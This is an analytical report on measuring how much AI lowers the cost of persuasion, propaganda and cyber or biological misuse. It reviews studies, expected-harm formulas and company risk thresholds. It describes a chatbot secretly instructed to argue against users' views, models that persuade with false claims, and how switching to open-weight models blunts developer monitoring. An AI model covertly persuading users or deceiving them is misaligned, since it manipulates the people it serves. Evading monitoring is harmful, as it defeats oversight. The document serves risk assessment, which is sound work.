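A hacker soon knows whether an attack has worked, but a propagandist rarely does. Most people never see a given message, and most of those who see it ignore it. An assessor has to keep three quantities apart: the cost of producing a message, the cost of getting someone to attend to it, and the change in opinion once they do. Together they give a price:

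cost per persuaded person = (production cost + attention cost) / share of people who change their minds

Suppose a message costs 40 cents per person to write and $2 per person to get read, and one reader in 20 changes their mind. Each changed mind then costs $48. An AI that writes the messages for free lowers that to $40. One that halves the cost of getting people to read them lowers it to $28, and one that doubles the share of readers who change their minds lowers it to $24. When thousands of people read the same post, the writing already costs almost nothing per reader, so free writing saves even less.

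Most studies measure only one of the three quantities, and they define it in different ways. The studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) variously recorded changes in attitude, intentions, compliance and how persuasive people found a message. The last is a poor substitute for the others. Chen, Kalla and colleagues point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that people's ratings of a message rarely match its measured effect. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model in 2024.

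Even a change in attitude can mean either a rise in the share of people who support a policy, which is what the formula needs, or a shift in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. If everybody moves from 20 to 30, the average rises by 10 points, but the share of people who support the policy stays the same.

### The cost of writing

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) modelled the cost of producing short social media posts. Musser estimated from job adverts and press reports about Russian propaganda offices that a writer earns $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produces 5 to 25 posts in that time. The cost per post, which is the hourly wage divided by the number of posts per hour, averages about 44 cents.

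With AI, the model writes drafts and a person checks them. Suppose that checking is *α* times as fast as writing, that each draft costs *IC* in computing, and that a share *p* of the drafts is usable. The cost of one usable post is then:

(*w* / (*αL*) + *IC*) / *p*

Dividing by *p* accounts for the drafts the checker throws away. Computing costs little, so AI saves money when *α* is greater than roughly 1/*p*. For example, someone who checks five times as fast as they write breaks even when one draft in five is usable.

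Nobody had measured *α* for propaganda, so Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing *α* at random from between 2 and 10 and the other inputs from their own ranges. On average, AI began to save money when 25% of its drafts were usable. In a plain-language summary for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Musser adds that AI was cheaper in almost all cases once half the drafts were usable. If three-quarters were usable, content would cost about 67% less, saving about $3 million on ten million posts. A highly reliable model could save at most about 70%.

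Musser assumed that most campaigns would need a person to check every draft, which was realistic for the models of 2023. Without that check, a post would cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents, or about 98% less than a human-written one on average. Current models presumably bring propagandists' costs much closer to that range.

But the model leaves out the cost of distribution, and Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. If writing takes 30% of an operation's budget, a 70% saving on writing lowers the total by 21%, and a 98% saving lowers it by 29%. More than three years of progress in AI writing would then have saved the propagandist only another 8% of the original budget.

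The model can also be used to estimate how much a safeguard costs a propagandist. A developer that monitors its users can cut off a propagandist, who then has to spend time setting up new accounts. If the only alternative is human writers, perfect monitoring could cost a campaign of ten million posts up to about $3.5 million, which would cancel the saving from using AI. If the propagandist can switch to an open-weight model that is 90% as reliable, the same monitoring costs them less than $250,000.

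Evidence from real operations suggests that propagandists use AI for writing, and that at least some choose open-weight models. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented or slanted news, largely through a network of websites made to look like news outlets. Its operators had left AI prompts in some of the published text. A comparison of seven models suggested that the operators had most likely used Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family. Repetition in the articles was another sign of AI, although Musser had expected AI to make propaganda less repetitive.

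Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed people who make political content in India and people who counter propaganda there and in Taiwan. AI helped propagandists work across languages and formats and avoid detection. Deception was not the main purpose, and Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce the risk of legal trouble or damage to their reputation.

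*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests how far current models will help spread claims from real Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations. It also notes that the major AI companies increasingly report state-backed misuse of their own models. Those reports cover the production of material but don't show how many readers changed their minds, so nobody can use them to calculate the price of persuading someone.

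### The cost of attention

Chen and colleagues' 2025 study is useful because it covers all three quantities. It compares chatbots with the methods that political campaigns already use.

In the first experiment, people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, chatted with a bot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The bot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. Compared with the unrelated video, each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The second experiment compared a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three different issues, and again the chatbot was no more persuasive. The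 two experiments had 10,417 participants in total.

Since the effects were similar, the comparison depended on what it costs to get people's attention. For advertisements, Chen and colleagues used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, which campaign professionals had given them for the 2024 election. They also reduced the effect, because people pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a paid survey. Of the 12 experts they asked, the median thought that an advertisement would keep 14% of its effect in the real world. The lowest estimate was 1% and the highest 60%. The team chose 1%, so the lasting effect fell from 5 points to 0.05:

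$0.05 per view / 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

To estimate the cost of persuasion by chatbot, they paid for real conversations. Meta advertisements inviting people to chat produced conversations at $3.68 each, including 5 cents to run the model. Offering participants $1 lowered the cost to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific lowered it to $2.39. Assuming that a chatbot would keep its full effect of 5 percentage points, they calculated costs of $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter.

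The chatbot is cheaper only because the effects of the two methods are discounted so differently. At $50 per 1,000 views, the cost of advertising per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share of its effect that remains after the discount. If that share is more than about 2%, advertising is cheaper than the chatbot under all three ways of finding people to talk to it, and the median expert's estimate was seven times that.

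| Assumption | Advertisements | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2025 | $100 | $48–$74 |
| Advertisements keep 14% of their effect | $7 | $48–$74 |
| Both keep 14% | $7 | $341–$526 |
| Video views at Google's prices, $2.70–$8.10 per 1,000 | $5–$16 | $48–$74 |
| A conversation costs as much as a click on a health advertisement | $100 | $44–$85 |
| The persuader already has an audience, and pays only to run the chatbot | $100 | $1 |

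The price per click comes from *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), which paid $2.17 to $4.19 for each click on advertisements for reliable health accounts. The price in that row assumes everyone who clicks goes on to talk to the chatbot. If only half did, it would be $88 to $169.

The last row matters most for the owner of a popular chatbot, who doesn't have to buy attention. But the $1 price also depends on users having a political conversation as long and focused as the one in the experiment.

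Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots were harder to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered $1, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages in a conversation. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000. A month of video advertising would reach an estimated 42 million people and persuade 21,000.

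The audiences differ in size, so these totals don't show a clear advantage for video. Of the people who see an advertisement, the chatbot campaign persuades 0.044% and the video persuades 0.05%. These rates are close because the chatbot is far more persuasive, but fewer than 1% of people talk to it. The stronger objection is that almost nobody has tried to recruit millions of people this way, so the price might rise and the response rate might fall as the campaign grows.

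The published version appeared in 2026. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a range of $48 to $75 instead of $48 to $74, with advertisements still at $100. The first experiment now has 5,150 participants instead of 5,198. The conclusion about scale is the same.

### Stronger persuaders, stronger competition

The claim that chatbots are only as persuasive as advertisements soon became outdated. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5.

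On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9 points. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the team estimated the advertisement's effect from the earlier study.

If the lasting effect grew as much as the immediate one did on immigration, the chatbots' cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49. That is a guess, because this time the team measured opinions only right after the conversation. Even then, advertisements would be cheaper if more than about 3% of their effect lasted.

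The baseline matters here too. In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8, both compared with an unrelated video. If the baseline is a post-AI one, such as a competitor's chatbot like Grok 4, Claude adds about 7 points.

Other studies have used written messages as the baseline. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that short texts by GPT-4 beat those of professional political consultants by 2 to 3 points overall. The advantage appeared only on right-leaning messages, and on the others the two were about equal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. A study that tested only written messages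 would therefore have underestimated how persuasive the same models could be.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models against the toughest human competition so far. In text chats about British policy, the models competed with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The study measures all effects as shifts in average agreement, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

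| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Shift they caused | AI's lead | AI's effect divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | £12 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 2.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 1.9 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points | 1.4 |

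The AI's effect hardly changes from row to row, but its advantage over people falls from 2.7 times to 1.4 times as it is compared with more skilled persuaders. The 2.7 figure fits a threat from volunteers who argue online, and the 1.4 figure fits a threat from a government that can hire and train the best debaters. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

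Canvassers shift opinion more than ordinary people do, but they cost more for each point of change. A 14-minute conversation, the typical length in the first experiment, costs about £33 with a canvasser and £2.80 with an ordinary person, or about £4.70 and 60p per point. The researchers chose the wages, and these figures leave out bonuses and preparation, so they are a poor guide to what a real campaign would pay.

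AI loses much of its price advantage when somebody has to pay for the audience. If an AI conversation costs 5p to run, a point costs about 0.4p, roughly 150 times less than from an ordinary person. If it also costs £2 to get each listener to take part, a point costs 16p from the AI and £1.02 from the ordinary person, so the AI is only about six times cheaper.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. An assessor would therefore find a lot of uplift when comparing whole conversations, but none when comparing message by message at equal length.

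The advantage depends on people reading long replies, so it might disappear in places that don't encourage this, including comment sections and many others where propagandists look for an audience.

In a final experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and professional canvassers raised it by 7p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years, though in the experiment they had to type. Giving away part of a small bonus is real behaviour, but it is very different from making a large donation or changing one's vote.

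### Accuracy, personalisation and duration

A model can score high on persuasion by making false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) checked more than 466,000 factual claims from 19 models. The training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a 2025 *Nature* commentary by Vargiu and Nai, adds that chatbots made more errors when they argued for right-wing positions.

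In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Accuracy therefore has little effect on what it costs to change someone's mind, but it matters a great deal for harm. A voter persuaded by true facts they didn't know may be better off, unlike one persuaded by invented facts, but a count of persuaded voters includes both. An assessor interested in harm should report how many people the AI persuaded with false claims, and compare that with ordinary campaigning, which can also mislead people.

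Researchers disagree about how much facts contribute to persuasion. In the 2026 experiments with debaters, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and AI made about 37 of them, or 12 when slowed down. But slowing the AI also shortened its messages, so it's unclear whether the number of claims or the length of the messages made the difference. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that prompting models to rely on information didn't make them more persuasive overall. It helped Claude but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11. Citing sources and numbers wasn't clearly linked to changes in opinion, but urging people to take a specific action was strongly linked to them.

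Personalisation has mattered less than many people feared. In the 2025 study of 19 models, giving models a person's initial views, and in some tests their age, gender and politics, raised persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and never by more than one point. GPT-4 was also little more persuasive when it posed as a supporter of the reader's own party. AI makes it cheap to write a different message for every voter, but those messages may be little more persuasive than a good general one.

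Training for persuasion did more, raising the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, the same as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A propagandist with the skill to train a model would therefore have gained no persuasive power by using that version of GPT-4o instead.

The price of changing a mind depends on how long the change lasts. In the 2025 study of 19 models, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. After four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect that either the AI or the human persuaders had any effect on a new decision about donating.

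These results show that the cost of persuading a voter with Chen and colleagues' 2025 chatbot conversations depends on how long the effect has to last. Based on the immediate effect of 13 points, each persuaded voter costs $18 to $28. Based on the effect after five weeks, the cost is the published $48 to $74. If only 14% of the immediate effect remains after several months, as in the 2026 follow-up, the cost rises to between $131 and $202. The first range applies to someone trying to sway an election the next day, and the last to someone seeking lasting support for a policy.

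### When nobody asks for the argument

In all of these experiments, people took part in a conversation they had agreed to. A chatbot's owner could instead slip political arguments into ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 American voters. Kalla had also worked on both of Chen's studies.

The team built its own chatbot, with web search, voice and a phone app, and let people get used to it for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once in a conversation. The other participants used the same chatbot without this instruction. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive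 conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point, which is not statistically different from zero (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was small but statistically significant, at 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

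Part of this tenfold gap is due to reach. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money, and they expected nearly everyone to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had done so. The team then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home screen, which brought the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

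The instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so limited reach accounts for a factor of about two, and the weakness of the message accounts for the other factor of about five. Those who heard the argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, far below 0.36. They typically read about 54 words on basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded.

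A separate test suggests that the chatbot could persuade people without telling them it was trying to. The team paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, and secretly instructed some of the chatbots to take a positive view of it. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income, and most of the change remained three weeks later. The hidden instruction worked much better when people had a reason to discuss the topic.

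Shopping may give a chatbot an opportunity to persuade people, because they have already raised the subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose among books, some of them sponsored. By chance alone, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. The share was 22% in the least persuasive condition and 61% when a chatbot tried to persuade them. Other versions of the persuasive chatbot reached 41% and 56%. The result is weak evidence about political beliefs, which people may hold more firmly than a preference for one unfamiliar book.

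The formula also omits how covert persuasion affects users' opinion of the chatbot. Users of the altered chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but they were being paid to have at least ten conversations a week. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people per conversation but lose more customers.

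Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That follows if the concern is a company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions, but less clearly if it is a campaign that can pay people to talk to a chatbot, or a future in which many more people ask chatbots how to vote. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

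The table compares the three ways of reaching an audience of 10 million. The first two columns use Chen and colleagues' 2025 assumptions, and the third is based on the covert experiment.

| | Video advertisements | Meta advertisements that pay people to chat | Covert arguments in a chatbot people already use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per persuaded person | $100 | About $73 | Very little for the chatbot's owner, apart from lost customers |
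| Effect on someone who gets the message | 0.05 points | 5 points | About 2 points |
| People persuaded out of 10 million | 5,000 | 4,400 | 100,000 |

The paid conversations beat the advertisements on price and both alternatives on strength, but they come last on reach. The weakest form of AI persuasion persuades the most people, though the estimate of 100,000 is very uncertain because the true effect could be zero or more than three times as large. The figures also cover different issues and were measured at different times. The first two columns count people who still agreed five weeks later, while the covert figure comes from the end of the eight weeks.

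Even so, the comparison shows why a result of 21 points against 1 doesn't settle which method is more dangerous. To match the covert total, a company that argued openly would need about 5% of its users to have the conversation. When Chen and colleagues offered people on Meta a dollar to have one, fewer than 1% of those who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages.

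## Turning a measured saving into expected harm and a threshold

A government that learns how much AI cuts the price of a break-in still doesn't know how much more harm to expect. That also depends on how many people attack, how often they try, how often they succeed and what each success costs the victims:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Marginal risk is the result of this formula with the AI system minus the result without it.

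### Where each measure enters

Saving money or time mainly affects the number of attempts per actor, because people can repeat a cheaper or quicker attack more often. Reducing the skill or access needed affects the number of actors, by letting in people who could not attack before. Quality affects the chance of success or the damage. A bigger scam email campaign means more attempts if each email counts as an attempt, or more damage per attempt if the whole campaign counts as one.

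In the earlier hypothetical fraud, AI cut the cost of an attempt from $70,000 to $50,000 and raised its chance of success from 5% to 6%. Suppose 100 fraudsters each have $350,000 a year to spend on attempts, and each success costs the victims $2 million.

| What people do | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Expected harm a year | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 5 | 5% | $50 million | – |
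| Fraudsters spend the saving on more attempts | 100 | 7 | 6% | $84 million | $34 million |
| Fraudsters keep the saving | 100 | 5 | 6% | $60 million | $10 million |
| Fraudsters make more attempts, and 20 newcomers join | 120 | 7 | 6% | $101 million | $51 million |
| Fraudsters make more attempts, but victims grow warier | 100 | 7 | 4% | $56 million | $6 million |

The AI is the same in the last four rows, and a study of its effect on cost would find the same saving in each. The marginal risk still ranges from $6 million to $51 million because it depends on three things that such a study doesn't measure.

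Intent matters, since most people who become able to commit a fraud never will. Deterrence matters too, because a gang that doubles its attacks may double its chance of arrest, and so may prefer to stay small. Concealment is another factor, and CSIS lists it among the changes that evaluators should measure. The formula has no separate term for it, but an AI that makes attackers harder to trace could raise the number of actors, the number of attempts or both.

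The third is the defenders' response. CSIS wants evaluators to check whether the same ability also strengthens the defence. It cites a US government contest in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. Whether such tools lower expected harm depends on how fast people install the patches.

### Shares and totals

A rate can stay the same while the total grows. Suppose that AI helps people find software flaws, and the number recorded in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. If attackers exploit 1.4% of them in both years, the number exploited doubles from 700 to 1,400.

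The share of flaws that attackers exploit hasn't changed, but the number of exploited flaws has doubled from 700 to 1,400. Measuring only the chance that attackers exploit a given flaw would therefore give an uplift ratio of 1.

The doubling wouldn't prove that harm had doubled. The flaws would have been in the software before anybody recorded them, and some attackers might already have known about them. Damage also varies widely from one flaw to another. To estimate expected harm from the count, an assessor would need to know how many victims there were for each exploited flaw and what they lost.

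### Counting each saving once

The formula multiplies its terms, so counting one improvement twice can greatly inflate the result. In the hypothetical fraud, $350,000 pays for 1.4 times as many attempts as before. Each attempt also takes 600 hours instead of 1,000, so 1.67 times as many fit in the same working year. Multiplying the two factors to get 2.33 would count the same improvement twice, because the fraudsters save money by paying for fewer hours. The right factor is 1.4 if they are short of money and 1.67 if they are short of time.

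A similar mistake is easy to make with published ratios. The fraud's 1.68-fold gain in successes per dollar already includes the better chance of success, so multiplying it by 1.2 for "quality" would count that improvement twice.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report led by the research group SaferAI, has rules for avoiding this. For example, some of its models give an attacker's preparations a 100% chance of success. If the preparations fail, no attack takes place, so the models count the failure as a lower number of attempts. If AI improves the preparations, the models count the benefit as a higher chance of success at later steps.

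Overlapping crimes cause the same problem on a larger scale. Some criminals steal passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs, who lock a company's data and demand payment. Adding the harm from stolen passwords to the harm from ransomware may count the same victim's loss twice.

### SaferAI's cyber models, step by step

The SaferAI team applied the formula to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It chose common, realistic attacks that it expected AI to help with. Because of this selection, the results can't be generalized to cybercrime as a whole, and the same is true of DeepMind's basket of attacks.

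For each scenario, the team first estimated the yearly damage without AI, using police figures, security companies' reports and expert review. In the scenario of ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, 10 gangs each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year. To check this against what criminals earn, the team calculated that the ransoms would bring in about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs, which it thought plausible.

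The team next linked AI test scores to the terms of the formula, using Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws. Experts imagined an AI that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones, then estimated how many gangs there would be, how often they would attack, how likely each step would be to succeed and how much damage would follow. Neither test covers ransom negotiation, so the team used Cybench's encryption puzzles as a stand-in. Many experts found it hard to generalise from them.

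The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They gave estimates only for ransomware against smaller companies, discussing them in a workshop before giving final ones. For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Finally, a computer drew values from the estimated ranges many thousands of times and multiplied the values in each draw, which gave a range of possible yearly damage. Each draw used only one expert's estimates, so that if an expert was pessimistic about several terms, the result reflected it.

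### What the models estimate

With the best AI of autumn 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. It rose further with a hypothetical AI that could solve all the test tasks. The table shows the size of the increase for ransomware against smaller companies. Its figures come from multiplying the most likely value of each term, which is how the team calculated its $102 million.

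| | No AI | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves all the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

The first product differs slightly from the published one, which was calculated with the damage rounded to $0.8 million. On this rough calculation, AI multiplies the harm by 2.5 and then by 5.7. In the middle column, small increases in all four terms combine into a large one. The chance of success rises most, by a factor of 1.7.

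How the estimates are summarized matters as much as the estimates themselves. The simulation's most likely total for the middle column is only $103 million, because the range is very lopsided, with its most common values near the bottom. This figure is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, which is a product of best guesses rather than the peak of a simulated range, and comparing them would suggest that AI added almost nothing. The paper warns that combining most likely values, as the table does, is statistically unsound, so the table is better evidence of the direction of AI's effect than of its size.

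With the AI of autumn 2025, 90% of the simulated totals lie between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range. The human experts expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about chances of success but disagreed about quantities such as the number of gangs, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower.

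No single term dominated across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought extra attacks would raise the risk of detection. Some of the human experts also doubted that gangs would want to attack much more often. Others pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, for example, required new partners to deposit one bitcoin, and learning to hack from an AI doesn't remove that requirement.

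Estimated harm fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that clumsy AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's and left out some of its very high values, which would lower the average even if AI had no effect. The lower estimates are therefore weak evidence that AI made these attacks less dangerous.

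The models leave out new defences and assume that attackers can use the AI without safeguards, both of which push the estimates up. The age of the AI pushes them down. The best AI systems of autumn 2025 solved about 55% of Cybench, while *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of about 93% by July 2026. On that test, at least, the newer systems nearly match the hypothetical AI in the last column.

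### Why a fivefold uplift doubled the forecast

There are no police figures for biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people to connect a trial result directly to the chance of a disaster. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site laboratory trial. They also asked them to estimate the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage.

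The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median forecast of such an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did (compared with 5% of those without AI), and 1.3% if half did. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore corresponded to roughly double the forecast risk.

The two numbers differ because the trial covers one part of what a novice would have to do, while the forecast covers every way people could cause a large outbreak. The forecast includes accidental leaks from laboratories, and attacks by experts and states that don't need a chatbot's help with basic techniques. Novices who master the techniques must also want to cause an outbreak, get materials and avoid being caught.

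Splitting the original 0.3% into two parts reproduces the forecasts quite well. Suppose 0.2 percentage points do not depend on novices' laboratory skill, and the other 0.1 rises in proportion to their success rate. A fivefold uplift then gives 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.7%, and a tenfold uplift gives 1.2%, close to the forecast of 1.3%. Nobody asked the forecasters for this split, but it shows how both numbers can be right.

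The forecasts are still opinions about something with almost no track record. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, again a 200-fold range. The virologists, who knew most about the laboratory work, were the worst at predicting the trial's result, with a median guess that 40% of novices with AI would succeed. After learning that the true figure was 5.2%, 65 people answered the survey again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

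Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what future trials would find. The median forecast for novices with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so most forecasters did not expect a result of 25% by 2030. They based their forecasts on the 2025 trial, and models have improved a lot since then.

### How thresholds name costs

Company policies usually describe an ability in words rather than use a formula like the one above, and stricter safeguards apply once a model has that ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) divides the process into two decisions. The company first decides whether a model could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. If it could, the company then decides whether the safeguards it adds are enough to go ahead.

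The table gives some of the wording used for the first decision.

| Company and document | Type of harm | Whose ability counts | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | "Novice" actors | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Biological and chemical | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Significantly help" them make and use weapons |
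| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Biological and similar | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Add "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Amazon, 2025 | Cyber | A "moderately skilled actor" | Give "material uplift" in finding and exploiting valuable flaws |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Cyber | A "low- to medium-skilled actor" | Give "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive attacks |

Four of the five name skill as the input that AI supplies. Google DeepMind's wording names resources instead, and it is the only one to mention expected harm. None gives an amount, so a company could decide that doubling novices' success rate is "meaningful" or that only a tenfold increase is, and an outsider couldn't show that it had broken its own rule.

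Anthropic has had this problem with its own higher threshold, which covers expert teams working on new kinds of weapons. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it said the wording was too vague to judge with confidence whether a model had crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, "many models" already had. Anthropic said it would probably revise the text, because that reading did not match the risk it had in mind.

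A threshold about help for novices also leaves out much of the danger. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, describes two cases from 2025. In one, a criminal with limited skills used an AI agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand up to $500,000 from them. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the hands-on work in an espionage campaign. A threshold about help for low-skilled people covers the first case but not the second, in which the attackers gained mostly speed and scale.

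Jackson and colleagues find that company thresholds for cyberattacks usually don't specify who attacks whom and how, and that government thresholds are vague. They want numerical thresholds, even if the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. Like SaferAI, they propose building these thresholds with Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related events so that new evidence about one updates the others.

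CSIS describes *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the updated guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, as taking a marginal-risk approach, which means measuring the difference AI makes. CSIS wants NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help develop separate tests for each type of attacker. Such tests would give a company evidence about whether that difference is "meaningful", but somebody would still have to decide how large a difference counts.

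Even thresholds that contain numbers differ on what counts as a catastrophe. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a model, sets it at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. The forecasting survey used 100,000 deaths, 2,000 times the Californian figure.

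### A common threshold based on expected harm

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed translating the companies' wording into expected harm so that outsiders could compare and audit it. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (likely range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They divide this among ten kinds of attack, then estimate how many extra attempts a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause and how often those attempts would succeed.

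The proposal then multiplies the estimated harm from public access by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 2 for open weights, because users can copy and modify the model, and far below 1 for access limited to vetted customers.

| Type of release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $136 billion |
| Public access | $68 billion |
| Public access with strong filters | $39 billion |
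| Vetted customers only | $0.3 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a $1 billion threshold taken from SB 53. To bring the figures below that threshold, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. On the central estimates, restricting the model to vetted customers would achieve this, but filters would not.

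The calculation counts only the extra attempts that AI brings about. It assumes that existing attackers succeed as often as before, and dropping that assumption could change that verdict. In the figures for phishing, AI adds 16 million attempts to the 80 million already made each year, and 12% of the new ones succeed, compared with 10% of the old. If the existing attackers also used the AI and reached 12%, the added harm from phishing would be $35 billion instead of $19 billion.

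Making the same change for every attack where AI raises the success rate brings the total for public access to about $164 billion. The figure for vetted customers rises from $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion. At the top of the range for global cybercrime, it would be $1.6 billion, which is above the limit, compared with the published $0.63 billion.

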